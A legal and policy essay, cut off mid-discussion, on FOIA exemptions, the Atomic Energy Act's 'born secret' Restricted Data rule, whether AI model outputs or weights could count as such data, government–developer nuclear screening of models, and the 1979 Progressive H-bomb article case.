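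Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that an agency has properly classified under an executive order. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), in which members of Congress sought reports on an underground nuclear test in Alaska, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review an agency's decision to classify a document. The next year Congress amended the act, over President Ford's veto, to require that documents be "properly" classified and to let judges inspect them in private to decide whether they were.

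Judges rarely use that power to overrule an agency. They give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements, and the federal appeals court in Washington accepts an explanation of the harm from disclosure if it is logical or plausible. One district judge found the government's explanation unconvincing and ordered the release of a document on the American position in trade talks that had collapsed years before. The appeals court reversed him in 2013 because it thought he had substituted his own judgement on foreign policy for that of the officials.

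An agency may also refuse to say whether it has any records if the answer would reveal a secret. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A requester can defeat it by showing that the government has officially acknowledged the same information, but a press report is not enough.

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects, even if it isn't classified. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA use a law protecting intelligence sources to withhold the names of researchers and universities involved in its mind-control experiments. An even broader 1959 law protects information about any activity of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes.

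For technology, the most useful of these statutes is probably 10 U.S.C. 130, which Congress passed in 1983. It lets the Secretary of Defense withhold technical data if three conditions hold:

- The Defense Department possesses or controls the data.
- The data has a military or space application. The definition covers blueprints, instructions, computer software and other information that someone could use or adapt to make or operate military or space equipment.
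- Nobody could lawfully export the data without a licence or other approval. If export regulations allow anyone to send it abroad under a general, unrestricted licence, the Pentagon must release it.

The Pentagon can therefore refuse to release unclassified software without showing that disclosure would damage national security. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of this power against Newport Aeronautical Sales, a company that wanted Air Force maintenance manuals to sell to repair contractors. But the statute applies only to the Defense Department, and it does not stop others who have the same data from publishing it.

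Without such a statute, an agency may have no way to protect dangerous information that it has not classified. The Navy withheld maps showing how far an explosion at a munitions depot in Washington state would reach, arguing that they were internal records. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters. Justice Elena Kagan suggested that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for help, and Congress gave the Pentagon a new statute within the year.

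### Is software a record?

An agency that receives a Freedom of Information Act request can first argue that the requested item is not an agency record, in which case it would not need an exemption to withhold it. An agency record is something the agency created or obtained and controls at the time of the request. The act covers information in any format, including electronic, but does not mention software.

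Courts have differed on whether computer tapes and software count as records that agencies must release on request. In 1976 a company asked for the National Library of Medicine's tapes of a large index of medical articles, to avoid paying the library's subscription fee. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused because the tapes were reference material and revealed nothing about how the agency worked. In 1998 a federal judge in California gave a similar reason for refusing to order the release of video-conferencing software from a government laboratory run by a contractor. But in 1993 a judge in Washington decided that programs government scientists had written for a medical study were records, because nobody could understand the study's data without them.

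The Pentagon's former regulation was similar. Software was not normally a record, but it could be one if it contained data that nobody could extract without it, or if it revealed an agency's policies or decisions. Its examples included computer models for forecasting budgets.

No court appears to have ruled on a records request for the weights of an AI model. An agency could argue that weights, like the library's tapes, are a tool it uses rather than a document about its work. A requester could answer that weights hold information from the training data that nobody can separate from the model, and that an agency using a model to make decisions has put part of its policy into the weights. The requester's argument seems stronger for a model that decides benefit claims than for a general-purpose assistant.

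Possession also matters. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a private grantee was not an agency record, even though the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. If a contractor kept the only copy of a model's weights, the agency could rely on that ruling to refuse a records request, although the agency's day-to-day control over the model might weaken its case.

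### The secret framework for reviewing frontier models

In 2026 a lawsuit began to test how these exemptions apply to the government's rules for AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

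Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, which the order does not describe as classified, for reviewing those models. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and help it choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

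The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration planned to give the details only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Sources told Axios that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)).

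Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the document (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

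On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed records requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information on software vulnerabilities.

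On 1 September Protect Democracy sued to speed up the response. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It quoted an unnamed White House official who had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said the administration would not "broadcast" it to everyone. The group also argued that the records would soon lose their value because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

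In mid-September the science office released 132 pages, almost completely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority.

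On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found under the narrower request, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government relied on Exemption 1, Exemption 3 and Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.
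- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the government's only listed record on legal authority. The government withheld it under Exemption 5.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated from 25 June to 17 September. The government cited Exemptions 1 and 3, along with Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information.

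The government listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's reported remark in August. The government may have classified the framework after the request, as Executive Order 13526 permits for unreleased documents. But it had already described the framework to companies. If it did so to employees without clearances, a judge might doubt that it had treated the text as a national security secret. The government also said that release could cause "grave damage", a phrase that does not match the wording for any of the three classification levels.

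Its other arguments for withholding the framework look weaker. For Exemption 3 it cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Rules for reviewing models do not look much like either. Exemption 5 generally does not let an agency withhold the rules it applies, although the government could answer that a voluntary framework binds nobody. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government. She criticised the use of "secret law", but her ruling does not bind other judges.

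The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, and Exemption 4 protects commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and has given to the government. Protect Democracy could argue that officials made the final choice of partners, and that their decision is not a company's business secret.

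Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. If Protect Democracy wins, the public will be able to read the framework, but the NSA's benchmarks will stay classified because the group did not request them.

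## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act, unlike the executive order on classification, makes information secret without an official decision. Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials starts out secret and stays so until the government releases it. Read literally, the rule covers data that a student works out from library books as well as data produced in a weapons laboratory. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", though Congress used neither phrase in the Act.

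### From wartime project to statute

The Manhattan Project kept almost everything about the atomic bomb secret, including the basic physical properties of the heavy elements. When the war ended, many of the project's scientists wanted basic research to be open again. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 gave them most of what they asked for. It encouraged the spread of basic science and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information", meaning the processes and techniques for achieving a result.

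The distinction between science and practical know-how was abandoned during the hearings. Quist records that one witness told senators the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also warned the senators that the Espionage Act did not bar people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered.

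In April 1946 McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate science from technique. It renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about nuclear energy. President Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

The senators did not expect the secrets to last. Their report, in a passage that the House Committee on Government Operations later reprinted, called them "secrets of nature" that other nations could and would discover. Secrecy had already alerted a Soviet physicist to the research. In 1942 G. N. Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

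The new commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents and had to review them before releasing them. In August 1948 it opened mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology to unclassified research. But it kept its restrictions on uranium and plutonium, so nobody could do open work on reactors.

By 1953 companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms into the nuclear business and allowed them to see Restricted Data if they accepted the commission's security rules. It barely changed the secrecy rule. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, had urged Congress to make atomic data "born free" except in specific categories such as weapons. An official panel made a similar recommendation in 1956. The commission objected that the military would then decide which reactor technology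 to keep secret, and Congress did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

### What counts as Restricted Data

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects:

1. The design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The 1946 Act had not mentioned design.
2. The production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction.
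3. The use of that material to produce energy. Congress had fusion as well as fission in mind when it revised this wording.

The definition leaves out only data that the government has declassified or formally moved to another category.

Because the definition covers "all data", most of the limits in Executive Order 13526 do not apply. The government does not have to own or control the information, and nobody has to show that its release would do damage. An official may still have to judge whether a document contains information that falls within the definition, but in theory any such information was already secret.

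The word "concerning", which links the data to the three subjects, is nearly as broad. A school lesson on how a reactor makes electricity would be Restricted Data if the government had not declassified the subject. In practice, therefore, the boundary depends on decades of declassification decisions and the guides that record them, some of which are secret. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress that outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale, because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was free to publish.

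### How data leaves the category

The 1946 Act allowed the commission to release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act relaxed the test to allow release if publication posed no "undue risk", and required the commission to review its secrets continuously. The Energy Department has made these decisions since 1977.

The Act sets no time limit on secrecy. While Congress was drafting it, a House bill would have ended secrecy after three years unless the commission found a specific need to extend it, but the final version omitted that clause. The automatic 25-year deadline in the executive order does not apply to Restricted Data. An old bomb design can therefore stay secret indefinitely without renewal.

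If the Energy and Defense Departments agree that some data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, they can transfer it to a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the data is still classified, but military personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances.

Declassification is hard to undo. For decades officials read the Act as forbidding them to reclassify data they had declassified. They came to regret some releases, partly because India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain declassified weapons information without classifying it, and the department's regulations limit that power to government information. Rules issued in 1998 also let the department classify new information in a subject it has already declassified, unless the information has spread widely in public.

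Companies can use Restricted Data without waiting for it to be declassified. In April 1955 the commission began issuing access permits, which let a firm see secret data relevant to civilian nuclear power if it agreed to obey the security rules, much as a defence contractor does. A new, limited clearance gave the firm's staff access to Confidential data.

### Crimes and injunctions

The Act has its own criminal provisions, which apply alongside the Espionage Act.

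| Section of title 42 | Conduct | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either of those things | 10 years |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
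| 2276 | Tampering with Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2277 | Disclosure by current or former officials, military personnel, contractors or licensees, or a conspiracy to disclose or receive | The defendant acted knowingly, with at least reason to believe that the data was restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A fine, which was $2,500 in 1980 |

Section 2274 covers "whoever" has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it can apply to outsiders. But it does not punish every disclosure. Under part (b), prosecutors must show that the person had reason to believe the data "will be" used for harm or foreign advantage, not just that they could be. Section 2277, the easiest offence to prove, applies mainly to insiders and carries no prison term.

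Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the Atomic Energy Act did not forbid merely possessing information that is secret from birth. The committee concluded that officials also could not require private researchers to submit their work for clearance.

Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction before information is disclosed, if the Energy Department judges that someone is about to violate the Act. The government lacked this kind of statutory authority in the Pentagon Papers case. An injunction does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so it is probably more useful against an outsider than a prosecution.

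### Does the Act cover private work?

The Atomic Energy Commission assumed from the start that the Act covered atomic information regardless of who sponsored the work. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced this assumption in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission that Congress had probably meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he suggested removing doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to the Act. The commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which took no action.

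The question mattered little while companies worked only under contracts or permits. In 1960 several firms wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which could enrich uranium for bombs in small, easily hidden plants. A regulation of April 1961 applied the commission's conditions to centrifuge work even if a firm did not want government data. In 1963 the commission's staff began drafting a more explicit rule, Part 26, that would require anyone sharing privately developed Restricted Data to have a permit.

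Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, thought in 1965 that the Act gave the commission no such power. He conceded that the definition and the criminal provisions, read alone, could include private data. But he expected Congress to announce so drastic a step openly, and he found the rest of the Act written for people with ties to the government:

- One section makes it the commission's policy to control Restricted Data, but Barrett read that as a statement of purpose that granted no power.
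- The clearance rules apply to contractors and licensees, which implies that the commission cannot control people who are neither.
- The power to make protective regulations covers data that someone "received" in connection with an activity authorised under the Act. A person who invents something has not received it.

Franklin Parks, the commission's lawyer, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit". He replied that the Congress of 1946 was determined to protect the secret of the bomb, so the sections had to be read together in that light. In 1966 Justice Department officials accepted the proposed rule on condition that its references to criminal penalties be removed.

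The New York City Bar Association objected in 1967, pointing out that Congress had never discussed privately generated data and calling the unqualified definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. It also thought the rule unconstitutional. The commission revised the draft repeatedly, sent it to outside lawyers in January 1969, and never issued it.

The text of the Act seems to support the government's position. "All data" has no exception for private work, and Section 2274 applies to anyone. Congress also provided for removing information about foreign nuclear programmes from the category, which would make no sense if the category held only American government data. Patterson's warning in 1946 shows that senators had at least heard about private discoveries. But one witness's warning is weak evidence that Congress meant to silence private inventors, and the commission's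 failure to issue Part 26 suggests that its lawyers expected trouble in court.

In June 1980, soon after the only court test of the born-secret rule, the Energy Department called the concept "vital" to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The test was the *Progressive* case, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The House committee published the history but deferred its findings on Restricted Data because newly released court documents had not reached it in time.

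One member, Paul McCloskey, asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey introduced a bill that would have excluded lawfully published data from the definition and required proof that a private citizen intended harm, but Congress did not pass it.

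### Tests on private work

Early on, the commission could often get its way by asking. In March 1950 it objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The four centrifuge companies that stopped work in the 1960s also did so at the commission's request.

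KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, posed a more difficult problem because its private work was generating born-secret data. Late in 1969 it consulted the commission about its plan to produce fusion by firing short, powerful laser pulses at pellets of fuel. The same physics could also help in designing hydrogen bombs. Without Part 26, the commission instead used no-cost contracts, under which companies accepted secrecy rules without receiving federal money.

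The company's fusion work continued at its offshoot KMS Fusion, founded in 1971. On 1 May 1974, KMS Fusion produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, and private investors had paid for all of the work, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. The firm then applied for federal funds and received a $350,000 contract in February 1975.

Its physicist Keith Brueckner applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970, and the government treated the application as Restricted Data until 1974. A patent examiner then rejected it because the Act forbids patents on inventions "useful solely" in atomic weapons. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1980, with the Energy Department's support, because the pellets also had a peaceful use.

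KMS is only a partial test of the Act's power over outsiders, since the company approached the commission and had good reason to cooperate. Students had less at stake. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. Classification could stop people from reading the design, but it could not hide that an undergraduate had produced one. Nobody built the bomb, so it is not clear that it would have worked.

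Two years later Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a report on a weapon called the TX-7 in the public library at Los Alamos, the town beside the weapons laboratory. The Energy Department classified the paper he wrote about it. The rule is awkward to apply when the government has left the source material where anyone can read it.

The clearest formal use of the doctrine concerns SILEX, an Australian company's process for separating isotopes with lasers. Isotope separation is a partial exception to secrecy from birth. Under Energy Department procedures, researchers can work openly on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge until a method shows reasonable potential to separate practical quantities of nuclear material, at which point information about it becomes classified.

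On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain private information about SILEX was Restricted Data. It was the first such decision under the 1998 regulations, which require the secretary or deputy secretary to make any decision to classify private data personally and in writing. The regulations make the doctrine milder in practice, because a company can expect a decision from a senior official before the department treats its work as secret. They are also hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the data should already have been secret.

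### AI outputs and weights

An AI model can combine scattered public facts much faster than Phillips could. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data under the Act as it stands, even if it assembled the instructions from open sources. The Act's definition does not depend on where the data came from, and the trial judge in the *Progressive* case stopped an article whose author had drawn largely on public material. Zhang and Henderson expected the risk to grow as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist, a level that frontier models have since passed.

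The first part of the argument is persuasive when the output is accurate and specific, because "all data" contains no exception for machine-written text. But the government would have to identify the data to act on it. If a chatbot produces ten plausible designs and nine are wrong, a lawsuit over the tenth would reveal which one to study. The department would also have to separate new information from facts it declassified long ago.

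It is harder to show that the developer has broken the law. Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that someone will use "such data" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that the judge in 1979 treated this condition as satisfied once he found the information dangerous. They add that developers have supplied evidence against themselves by publicly warning that their models might soon pose nuclear risks.

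A criminal court would probably want more than the 1979 ruling and a general warning about future models. The ruling was a preliminary injunction from one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it. A general warning also does not show that a company knew about a particular answer to a particular user. If the Energy Department told the company that a certain prompt produced a working design, and the company left the model unchanged, the government could seek an injunction with much better evidence of what the company knew.

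Zhang and Henderson suggest that openly released model weights might themselves be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. For a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, they think perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

The wording of Section 2274 gives them some support, because it covers any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. If a model has memorised a secret design and recites it on request, its weights are similar to an encrypted copy of the design. Publishing the weights would communicate the design to anyone who typed the right question.

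However, a filter affects whether a company communicates a secret to its users, not whether the model's weights are Restricted Data. A bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data, and a design inside a closed model would be too. If the argument about open weights is right, a closed model's weights could also be Restricted Data, and a company might break the law by giving them to engineers without clearances.

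The argument is weakest for a model that has memorised no design but could work one out. A skilled physicist has the same ability, and nobody treats the physicist as Restricted Data. The Act covers data, and it is a stretch to include the capacity to produce it. Engineers often cannot tell whether a model is recalling an answer or deriving it, so a court would need a test for retrieval, which neither the Act nor any decision supplies. The court might consider how many attempts the answer took and how much the user already knew.

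Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act could displace state laws on the nuclear risks of AI, such as parts of a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds for developers. But they doubt that restricting information is the right remedy if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

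### How developers and the government screen for nuclear secrets

So far, the government and at least one leading developer have handled this problem by cooperating. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the testers worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

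The arrangement helps because a company cannot easily check its model for secrets that its staff may not know. NNSA's experts can recognise a dangerous answer without explaining to the company what makes it right.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that, after a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones. Anthropic, NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's traffic in August 2025. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

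FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, and that Anthropic chose artificial ones to protect users' privacy. That sample is small compared with the variety of real conversations, and the classifier can flag innocent ones by mistake. Anthropic thought early results on real traffic were good. But the method depends on the company running the model itself, because someone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

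None of this is based on an order under the Atomic Energy Act. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models is also voluntary, and because of its secrecy, the public cannot tell whether it deals with Restricted Data.

### Why a general-purpose model falls outside the Act

The Act defines Restricted Data by subject matter, so even on a broad reading, a frontier model does not qualify merely because it is powerful. Methods for training a model on text, arranging its layers or making it reason longer do not concern weapons design, the production of nuclear material or its use for energy. The same methods can help a user write a contract or check a proof.

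If "concerning" included anything that helps a weapon designer, the Act would also cover calculus and fast computers. The commission's practice suggests a narrower reading, since it opened mathematics to unclassified research in 1948. The 1954 Act also lets the commission, and now the Energy Department, restrict information only where a law grants that power.

The commission had a similar problem in 1963, when some companies were developing devices that were meant for purposes unrelated to nuclear energy but would also be useful for producing bomb material. Its staff worried that leaving the devices unclassified would help other countries build weapons, and this was one reason for drafting Part 26. If officials struggled to justify controlling devices that could help make bomb material, they would have a far weaker case for controlling a method of training language models.

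Whether information is Restricted Data does not depend on whether the government owns it. Suppose a weapons laboratory trains a general-purpose model, then trains a copy further on secret warhead designs. The designs are Restricted Data, and the copy's weights probably incorporate them. Training the copy does not make the original weights, or the recipe for training them, Restricted Data. Congress would have to pass a new law to make that recipe secret from birth, and the law would face serious constitutional objections.

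## The Progressive case and the hydrogen bomb article

The only court test of the born-secret rule concerned a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, planned to publish it in the spring of 1979. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no security clearance. The government kept the article out of print for six months and then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

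### How Morland assembled the article

Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, thought secrecy kept Americans from noticing their country's nuclear weapons industry. In 1978 he and the editor, Erwin Knoll, asked Morland to write about it. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university. He had read a 1976 book by Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, that criticised the secrecy around the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. York left out "one truly central technological fact" because it was still secret. According to *From classified to commonplace*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Morland set out to find that fact.

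He used ordinary reporting methods. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading the *Congressional Record*, touring weapons factories and museums, interviewing Energy Department officials, and trying out his guesses on physicists who had no access to hydrogen bomb secrets. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two co-authors, all physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, were partisans in the case who reviewed the draft for the magazine and later helped the defence.

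The government doubted this account. It told the appeals court that Morland could write accurately only because somebody with access to classified material had given him "significant guidance" (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). But its case required only that the information fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher have the knowledge the Atomic Energy Act required, so it did not have to prove a leak (Goodale, 1979, *'Born Classified'*).

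### From the draft to the courtroom

Day sent the draft to outside reviewers in February 1979. The Argonne physicists found serious technical errors, a couple of ideas that were new to them, and none of the numbers a bomb designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar development programme. Most of them saw no harm in printing it. One, George Stanford, worried that it would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and prompt a country to begin work it would otherwise not have started. Day answered that the mystique only kept the public quiet and did not stop governments that had the means and desire to build the bomb.

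Another copy went to Ron Siegel, a graduate student, who passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. Day then sent the department a copy himself, with a letter asking it to check the article's technical accuracy. According to the court, that copy arrived on 27 February.

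The department could not answer Day's question without revealing the information it wanted to protect. On 1 March its general counsel, Lynn Coleman, called to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other nations. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the following day.

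The warnings also helped the government meet the "reason to believe" condition in Section 2274(b) of the Act, because after 1 March the editors knew the government's opinion of the article, though they could still dispute it.

The local judge disqualified himself, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March he heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order that barred the magazine, its employees and its agents from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article. He set a fuller hearing for 16 March, then moved it to 26 March because both sides asked for time to file more evidence.

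James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four large newspapers the next day, partly to stop the article from appearing elsewhere. One editor asked whether he cared about the precedent or the article itself. "Both," he replied. "Either would be sufficient." *The New York Times* at first said a monthly magazine could tolerate a delay of a week or two. By 25 March it had decided that the government had failed to prove its case.

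Much of the argument took place in secret. The court sealed sensitive evidence under a protective order of 14 March. The magazine's lawyers could consult a few scientists with clearances, but Morland, Knoll and Day were not allowed to see the government's secret filings, so they could not answer the most detailed evidence against them.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show that it would probably win at trial and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. He relied on sworn written statements and the lawyers' arguments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested that he appoint independent experts, but he thought they would only add more opinions.

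Warren's first premise was that a writer can create a secret from published material. The government argued that it could censor information from public sources if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Warren accepted that Morland had taken some facts from the public domain, but he gave weight to the skill of choosing the relevant ones, asking the right questions and guessing well. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few other readers could have done.

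Warren also concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in any public source. If that was right, he hardly needed the argument about synthesis. For this conclusion he relied heavily on Hans Bethe, a leading physicist. Bethe swore that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. On the other side, Theodore Postol of Argonne filed statements tracing concepts to published sources, including Bethe's own *Scientific American* article, which the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950.

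Bethe then argued the point in private letters with Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had designed hydrogen bombs and gave evidence for the magazine. The court never saw the ten letters, which Morland (2002) published in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder thought that a government serious about the hydrogen bomb would assemble a competent team, which would search the literature on civilian fusion research and work out the secret by comparing a handful of articles. Bethe agreed that they disagreed over whether to read those articles separately or together. He doubted that foreign weapons scientists had made the connection.

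Both men therefore believed that someone could assemble the secret from published articles, but they disagreed about how hard it would be. Kidder also had a 1977 letter in which Livermore's classification officer warned Washington that German scientists already knew one of the ideas. Bethe conceded that this was relevant but called it a "slow leak rather than a blow-out". In his last note he told Kidder, "On exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." Kidder took this as an admission that two of the published articles had revealed the secret. Bethe may have been conceding less, since Kidder's previous letter had made only narrow points about those articles.

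### Could the article speed up another country's bomb?

Warren did not think that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that a hydrogen bomb needs a large industrial base and a team of able scientists, and that "[o]ne does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster by steering it away from dead ends. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also found it significant that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

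In his letters, Bethe explained which countries he had in mind. West Germany and Japan could probably work out the principle but had decided against nuclear weapons. He worried about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil, which had competent scientists who might not find the main idea unaided. France had good physicists and strongly wanted the bomb, but had still taken many years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

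Kidder replied that the French delay could have had technical or political causes. A country developing a hydrogen bomb would also need a series of test explosions, at least one of them large, and would risk sanctions or even attack. He thought these deterrents mattered far more than a magazine article of uncertain accuracy. Bethe agreed that building the bomb was a major undertaking, but he wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence for as long as possible.

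Until the government went to court, a foreign laboratory could not know whether an amateur had guessed correctly, and this uncertainty protected the secret. Then Jack Rosengren, a government witness, stated in a public affidavit that the article described the basic design concepts of American hydrogen bombs. Kidder thought the statement went too far and gave the article an official endorsement. The Argonne physicists complained to Senator John Glenn about the same breach. The Energy Department classified their letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it anyway.

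Any government that asks for an injunction against publication has to show that the information is dangerous, which usually means confirming that it is correct. It can file the details under seal, but the lawsuit itself is public.

Warren's findings also differ on how certain the harm was. In two of them he wrote that the article "could" help certain countries get the bomb sooner. In a later one he wrote that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by doing so, which was the standard Potter Stewart had set in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren thought the government had met that standard, but he did not explain how a possible saving of time in a programme lasting years became a certain and immediate injury.

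### The statute and the unequal risks

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds. The documents in that case were between three and twenty years old, and the government had given no convincing reason why they affected national security, beyond possible embarrassment. Most important to him, the government now had a statute to rely on. He read the Act's ban on communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data to include printing it in a magazine, and found the ban neither too vague nor too broad as applied to these defendants.

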